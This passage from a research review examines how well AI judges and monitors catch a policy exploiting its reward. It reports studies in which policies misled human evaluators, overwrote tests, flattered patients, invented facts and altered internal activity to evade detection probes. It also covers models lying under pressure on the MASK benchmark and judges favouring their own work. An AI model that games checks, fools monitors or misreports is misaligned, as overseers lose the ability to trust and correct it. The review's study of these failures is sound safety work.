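Each policy then trained against an automated substitute for human approval. For the reading questions, the substitute was a reward model trained on either people's verdicts on similar arguments or votes on chatbot answers in general. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

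Next, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Change in overall approval |
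|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The policies' actual accuracy barely improved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy. Before training, the reading policy's arguments sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other. Afterward, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true answers instead, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

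The policies learned to exploit an imitation of human approval, and the same outputs then fooled these human evaluators, whom the policies had never trained against. A more capable imitation would not have solved this. Even a judge that predicted the evaluators' verdicts perfectly would have accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers, because the evaluators did.

Approval after full reflection should be a better standard than a three-minute verdict. The reading experiment comes close to comparing the two, because its answer key was the verdict of three to five people with no time limit. Training on approval widened the gap between quick and considered judgments. But anyone with enough time can answer most reading questions by checking the passage, which isn't possible for a question like how to weigh shorter hospital waits against less personal care. The study also didn't compare more and less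 capable evaluators, so we can't tell from it how much a better judge would have helped.

### Models as judges of research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion implied the same preference about 77% of the time.

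The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferred choice 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because on 92 pairs a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would reach nearly 60% on average. However, Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which is evidence of real skill.

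If a judge ranks a share p of random pairs correctly, and its scores and the true values are normally distributed, the correlation between them is

sin(π(p − 0.5)).

This is 0.31 for a judge that is right 60% of the time and 0.75 for one that is right 77% of the time. The best of 1,000 hospital plans would be worth about 1.0 with the first judge and 2.4 with the second, compared with 3.24 for a perfect judge. Both figures are too high, because the test used only pairs with a clear favorite.

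Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave a proposal too much credit for answering the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, a difference of only about three pairs. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often looked for techniques that a particular researcher liked. A value judge that learns from examples of approval could likewise learn the approvers' tastes instead of how to tell whether a plan is good.

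Opus 4.6 had also selected the proposals through several rounds of best-of-n, which makes the task harder for any model with similar errors. For example, the earlier judge whose errors are as large as the differences in true value ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, but only a little over 60% of pairs drawn from its own top-scoring tenth. In that top tenth, the proposals it overrates most also tend to be the worse ones, since a weak proposal needs a large error to get in. That might help explain why the lowest-scoring model agreed with the researchers only about 41% of the time, though a model that guessed could also score that low. The selection makes this test closer to judging optimized outputs than an ordinary benchmark is, even though no policy trained against any of the judges.

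The researchers' judgments may not be a reliable standard. A commenter on *TASTE* argued that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had given a considered opinion, because each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, by the commenter's calculation, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and had no web search. A model would also lose points if it disagreed with the researchers because it had noticed something they missed.

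### Whether judging improves with general capability

Judgment did not simply follow general capability among the models that Baig and colleagues tested. The stronger models did not clearly outperform the weaker ones, and only Fable 5 scored above chance, and then only narrowly. Hong (2026) reports a similar mismatch in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The research group Epoch AI graded six models by hand on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability, but on these tasks Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

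The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which matters for a developer who wants to use a copy of the policy as the judge. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased toward their own work, and sometimes more. Epoch's test covers one organization's tasks, and its staff set the standard, so a preference for the house style may explain some of the difference.

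*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a clear error of judgment in an earlier round of Epoch's tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It could run the experiment but misjudged what the result meant. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives a similar impression of its successor, calling it excellent at hard problems, poor at working out what users want, and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

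Other results fit the claim better. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose and interpret experiments. Each model worked on a fixed research problem by designing one experiment after another, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human attempts used 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to match them (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months.

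The crucial difference may be that each experiment in Sherburn's test returned a result that could correct a bad guess, while a judge that scores a hospital plan in advance gets no such correction. Choosing what is worth doing also seems harder than working out how to do it. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A value judge has to do both kinds of work, because it must assess whether a plan would shorten the waiting list and whether people would want it shortened that way.

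### What a rising score can mean

In these tests of models, nobody was optimizing against the judges. To measure exploitation, a researcher has to compare the judge's scores with the true standard as training continues. Here that standard is what people would approve of after full reflection, and nobody has a record of it.

In Zhou's experiment, a developer without the answer key would have seen only the pass rate rise from 0.72 to 0.94. If the judge had kept accepting 65% of wrong answers and rejecting 4% of correct ones, that rise would have meant that accuracy improved from about 23% to about 94%. With the key, Zhou could see that accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

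More judges would help if their errors were independent. Three judges that each accept or reject an answer produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The policy's accuracy and each judge's two error rates make seven unknowns, so a developer can solve for all of them without an answer key if every judge does better than chance. But Zhou's judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, and even the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment gave full marks to the policy's refusals. When judges share an error, a developer using this method counts their agreement as evidence that the answer is good.

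The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has called for benchmarks of reward models on tasks without uniquely verifiable solutions, such as research advice. Such benchmarks need labels, and each source of labels covers only part of the true standard for a good answer.

### Planted flaws

A developer can put known flaws into plans and count how many the judge misses. For example, the developer could edit the policy's hospital plans so that patients who fail to answer one letter lose their place on the waiting list. If the judge rejects all 200 edited plans, it probably accepts fewer than 1.5% of plans with that flaw. Repeating the test throughout training, with new plans each time, would show whether the policy's changing style was making the judge more lenient.

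Auditing games use the same idea. One team hides a fault in a model and another tries to find it. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) lists these games among the safety tasks whose results anyone can check, but notes that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving.

Results on planted flaws don't always hold for flaws that arise in training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly recognized bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them (AUC 0.993). It did little better than chance on wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

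### Delayed outcomes

The city could also carry out some plans and count how many patients had gone untreated two years later. Researchers have tried similar checks on judgments about research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This measures how well a model anticipates a field, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued would get no credit.

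*TastyBench* measured good research by how quickly papers gather citations. Leading models predicted this badly, but according to the project's own summary, citations are probably a flawed measure. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided the wait by reconstructing 1,099 proposals from conference submissions that reviewers had already scored for soundness. This is far more data than 92 pairs, but the labels are again people's verdicts.

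Outcomes would usually come too late to help a value judge. In Wang's experiments, policies had made substantial progress toward exploiting the judge within 50 training steps. The city would also see outcomes only for plans it carried out, most of which the judge would have favored. Those outcomes would still need evaluating, because a count of untreated patients could show that a forecast was false but not whether a shorter list was worth the harm to them.

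### Agreement after long deliberation

Long deliberation is the check that most resembles the true standard. The researchers who scored safety proposals agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. After discussion, they agreed with colleagues from a separate discussion 49% of the time, no better than before. Agreement was 68% where they were strongly confident, but those cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

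Baig and colleagues also classified the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know of relevant earlier work, both of which discussion can fix. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Further discussion may never resolve differences in weighting. If people remain divided about a hospital plan after reflection, a single score for their approval hides the division.

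Even so, a developer could show panels a sample of plans from early and late in training and keep the panels' verdicts out of the reward. If the judge's scores rose but the panels' approval did not, that would be strong evidence of exploitation. The panels would need to review about 350 plans from each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 70% to 60%. At the safety researchers' pace, with four people each spending ten minutes on every plan, this would take about 470 hours of work. Genuine reflection would take many times longer, and the panels could still miss a flaw that the policy had learned to hide from people.

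## Whether a judge that can detect exploitation reports it

To stop an exploit, a value judge must be able to detect it, use that ability while scoring, and report the exploit in its score. Making the judge more capable directly improves its ability to detect exploits, but may not make it more likely to use that ability or report what it finds.

### A flattering plan

Suppose the policy writes a hospital plan that opens by praising the council's compassion and later requires patients to reconfirm their place on the waiting list online within ten days. The list would shrink mainly because frail and elderly patients would miss the deadline, but the judge gives the plan a score of 0.92.

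The judge may be unable to work out who would miss the deadline. A more capable or better-informed judge would probably avoid this failure of detection.

Alternatively, the judge may fail to apply an ability it has. It may correctly identify which patients would lose their place when asked, but never take this into account when scoring, so the praise and the tidy layout decide the score.

In a failure of reporting, the judge detects the harm internally, but its score doesn't reflect it. The judge may have learned from people who rated such plans highly, so it gives the score they would have given. Or its instructions may be to encourage the council.

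In all three cases the score is 0.92, and training reinforces the plan just as strongly.

### Ability that a judge doesn't use

A judge can fail to apply what it knows without any motive to hide something, as Zhou's judge did when it accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that a judge's leniency also depends on where the judged text appears. They asked ten models to rate code and computer actions, either in a new conversation or as a follow-up to the model's own earlier turn. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own.

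On one set of coding tasks, ratings given in a new conversation separated working code from broken code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.89 when a model wrote and rated the code in the same reply. In another setting, this bias toward its own work made a model five times as likely to approve code with a planted security flaw. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when asked in a follow-up.

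More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and the bias was weak or absent when another model had actually written the code. Tests on a fixed set of other models' outputs can therefore make a judge look more reliable than it will be on its own work. Part of the remedy is easy, since a developer can always show the judge a plan in a new conversation.

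A model can still prefer its own writing when it judges in a new conversation. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. They also fine-tuned two weaker models to get better or worse at recognizing their own summaries. The better a model recognized its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. They suspect that recognition causes the preference but say their experiments don't prove it.

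Newer models also prefer their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 positions on average. This could happen even if the models didn't recognize their own answers, because a model that holds a mistaken view about a treatment will tend to write it down and later agree with it.

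Much of a judge's apparent favoritism toward its own answers may be a failure to detect that they are bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge tends to write bad answers to questions that are too hard for it, and may then be guessing when it judges them. They replaced the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. That rate accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

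The remainder did not always shrink as judges got larger. On one set of open-ended requests, a Qwen2.5 judge with 0.5 billion parameters preferred its own inferior answers about 50% of the time, and one with 32 billion did so 22% of the time. But the smaller judge was just as likely to choose another model's inferior answer, while the larger one chose its own about 12 percentage points more often than another model's.

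### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem of failures of reporting with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet their videos still look good. The predictor has to represent the tampering in some form to predict those videos correctly, and the problem is how to make it report the tampering to people.

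An obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People can train it only on cases they understand, and must hope that its answers stay truthful in harder ones. Two different reporters would do equally well in this training: a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when something would fool people. If the diamond is gone but looks safe on the video, the direct translator answers that it is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

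If people make mistakes in the training data, training favors the human simulator. Suppose raters score 10,000 hospital plans and get 300 wrong because those plans flattered them. A judge that always gave the correct score would match 97% of the ratings, while one that predicted the raters perfectly would match them all. A more capable judge can learn which plans fool people, which a weak judge may be unable to do, so greater capability could make the scores of a judge trained on these ratings less truthful.

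Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to get a direct translator and found a possible counterexample to each.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Have one person secretly tamper with the vault and label the result | The reporter learns to spot every trick that people could think of, but not tricks that rely on facts they don't know |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | Training may teach the predictor things faster than assistants can explain them |
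| Search for the best model of the world that people could adopt | The best model may not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond" |
| Penalize complicated reporters | Translating from a very large predictor may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Penalize slow reporters | Simulating a person may be quick enough on the training questions |
| Penalize reliance on the last steps of the prediction | What people will believe may be settled before what will actually happen |
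| Penalize reporters that would work with many different predictors | A human simulator can check for the right predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Check that answers to different cases fit together | The reporter may learn to look consistent |

These counterexamples only have to be possible, because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. Ordinary training might well produce a direct translator in practice, but developers can't easily check which kind of reporter they have. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the most common way to find out what a model has learned is still some variation on asking it.

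The report deals only with plain factual questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room. How many patients would lose their place on the list is such a question, but whether people would approve of the plan on reflection is not. A value judge is supposed to predict human approval, so simulating people isn't a fault in itself. Informed oversight needs more than a well-informed judge because such a judge can still go wrong by simulating people whom the plan has misled, instead of people who know everything the judge knows about the plan.

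### Accuracy and honesty

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested whether larger models are more honest or only more accurate. They asked a model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, such as writing publicity for a company with something to hide. They counted a model as accurate if its belief was true, and as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted its belief.

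None of the leading models compared was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. The share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

The negative figure may exaggerate how much scale reduces honesty. A model without a consistent belief can't lie by this definition, and larger models gave consistent answers more often, so they had more opportunities to lie. Even so, greater knowledge clearly did not make the models more honest.

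MASK doesn't test judges, and most judges are told to score accurately. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in its summary of the benchmark. In the one closest to a judge's situation, the model receives certain facts privately and is encouraged to tell the user something else. A judge that has read the reconfirmation rule and is told to support the council's proposals is in a similar position.

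The results also suggest that models can be made more honest. Models of similar accuracy differed widely in honesty, which Ren and colleagues attribute to developers' choices and fine-tuning. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12 and 9 percentage points. Training their internal activity to resemble that of a model told to be honest raised the scores by 7 and 13 points. Neither method came close to eliminating lies.

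A model can make a false statement even when it has access to the correct information. After GPT-4o answered under pressure, the researchers took it out of its role and asked whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched their labels of lies and honest statements 84% of the time.

### Why matched judges share blind spots

Even a perfectly honest judge can't report a mistake that it makes itself, so if it tends to make the same mistakes as the policy, it will miss the errors that matter most.

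*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on a public set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but so did more accurate models from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key, less accurate models scored too high, because mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low, so a policy that became more accurate than such a judge would have some of its correct answers marked wrong.

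Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. If the actual figure is 84%, halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to answers. Across 130 models, more accurate models were more similar to their peers from other developers.

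They also found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Newer models follow the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With a correlation of ρ, n judges provide about as much independent evidence as

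n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges whose errors are unrelated. For these three, that is 1.4.

The same correlation matters for a single judge that oversees a policy. Suppose each errs on 8% of questions about hospital plans, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. When the policy is wrong, the judge is also wrong with probability

0.08 + 0.56 × (1 − 0.08),

or about 60%. With independent errors, it would be 8%.

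Much weaker open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the leading models (a correlation of 0.07). By the same reasoning, such a judge would miss about 45% of the policy's errors, fewer than the more accurate judge would. It would also be wrong on about a third of the questions that the policy gets right, so it would be better used to flag answers for closer review than to supply the reward.

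A judge from another family may therefore help, but choosing one from a different company doesn't guarantee it. The errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of models from the same company (0.40). Adjusting for how hard each question was for the open models hardly changed the correlation. Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. Shared training data and similar training methods are plausible causes. Both are likely when developers choose a judge to match the policy's capability, and certain when the judge is a copy of the policy.

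A judge of another type may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language-model judges, even when they reasoned at length, repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, which is a differently built kind of judge. Some of these may not be real errors, since the people who supplied the labels also disagreed.

### Judges that only look for exploitation

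In November 2026, Wong and colleagues tested judges whose only task was to report exploitation. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in three settings with flawed rewards, which it could exploit by overwriting the tests that checked its code, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or filling a biography with invented facts. A second model, called a monitor, looked for reward hacking in general, without being told about the particular flaw. Training then penalized the outputs that the monitor flagged.

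On the coding tasks, four monitors were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it. After training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, the policy solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% after training with the less capable Qwen3 235B. This supports using a more capable judge, though the researchers want tests of more models.

The policy learned to make its exploits look legitimate. It added an explanation after the code in 5% of its exploits without a monitor and 29% with the Qwen monitor. It also printed labeled test results more often with the monitor. Each of these features was only weakly related to whether the monitor missed an exploit, so they probably explain only part of the monitor's failure.

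These tricks also worked on judges that were not used in training. In three runs, the Qwen monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three monitors from other model families fell by 30% to 34%. The researchers also simulated monitors that made random errors. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher, because random errors gave the policy no pattern to learn.

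Detecting an exploit helps only if the response is strong enough. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the policy from cheating. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating but increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. When the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity, the policy learned to change that activity so that the probe no longer detected the cheating. With the heaviest penalties, 40% of runs ended with the policy giving only wrong answers.

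In the other two settings, a better design largely worked. Wong and colleagues used a more capable judge, had it flag outputs on weaker suspicion, and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. Flattery of patients then fell to the level seen in training without the flawed reward, and accuracy did not decline. In the biographies, the new design stopped the fabrication entirely. These results are encouraging for a value judge, although a wrong diagnosis and an invented fact are easier to establish than a misjudgment of what people would approve of.

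### Telling an incapable judge from an unforthcoming one

Wong and colleagues did not test whether their monitors could have recognized the missed exploits if prompted differently, so the results don't show whether each miss was a failure of detection, application or reporting.

For the flattering hospital plan, a developer could first ask the judge, in a new conversation and without requesting a score, which patients would miss the ten-day deadline. A correct answer would show that the judge can detect the harm. The developer could then remove the praise and ask for a new score. If the score drops from 0.92 to 0.4 with the deadline unchanged, the praise had kept the judge from lowering the score for a harm it could detect.

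If the judge can't answer, the developer could supply a relevant fact, such as how few patients over 80 use the hospital's website. If the judge then sees the problem, it had been missing information. If it still misses the problem however the developer words the question, it probably can't make the inference. A larger model getting it right from the same text would be further evidence of that.

A failure of reporting is harder to establish because the judge's own answers are in doubt. The clearest sign would be a prediction that conflicts with those answers. For example, the judge might predict that hardly anyone over 80 will remain on the list next year, with no rise in treatments or deaths, but answer "no" when asked whether the plan removes elderly patients. Its prediction would depend on the same removals that its answer rules out. Christiano and colleagues use a similar standard to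 decide whether a model "knows" that its answer is wrong.

Developers could also plant flaws in plans and train a probe to detect them from the judge's internal activity. If the probe also detects new kinds of flaws in plans that the judge scores highly, the judge probably has information that isn't reflected in its scores. But the probe could have learned only what looks wrong to people, so the test should include flaws that people would miss. Developers would also have to keep the probe out of the training reward, or the policy might learn to write plans that fool the probe too.

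If none of these tests finds anything, the judge probably can't detect the harm. But the tests would also find nothing if the judge had the information in a form that neither the questions nor the probe could reach.
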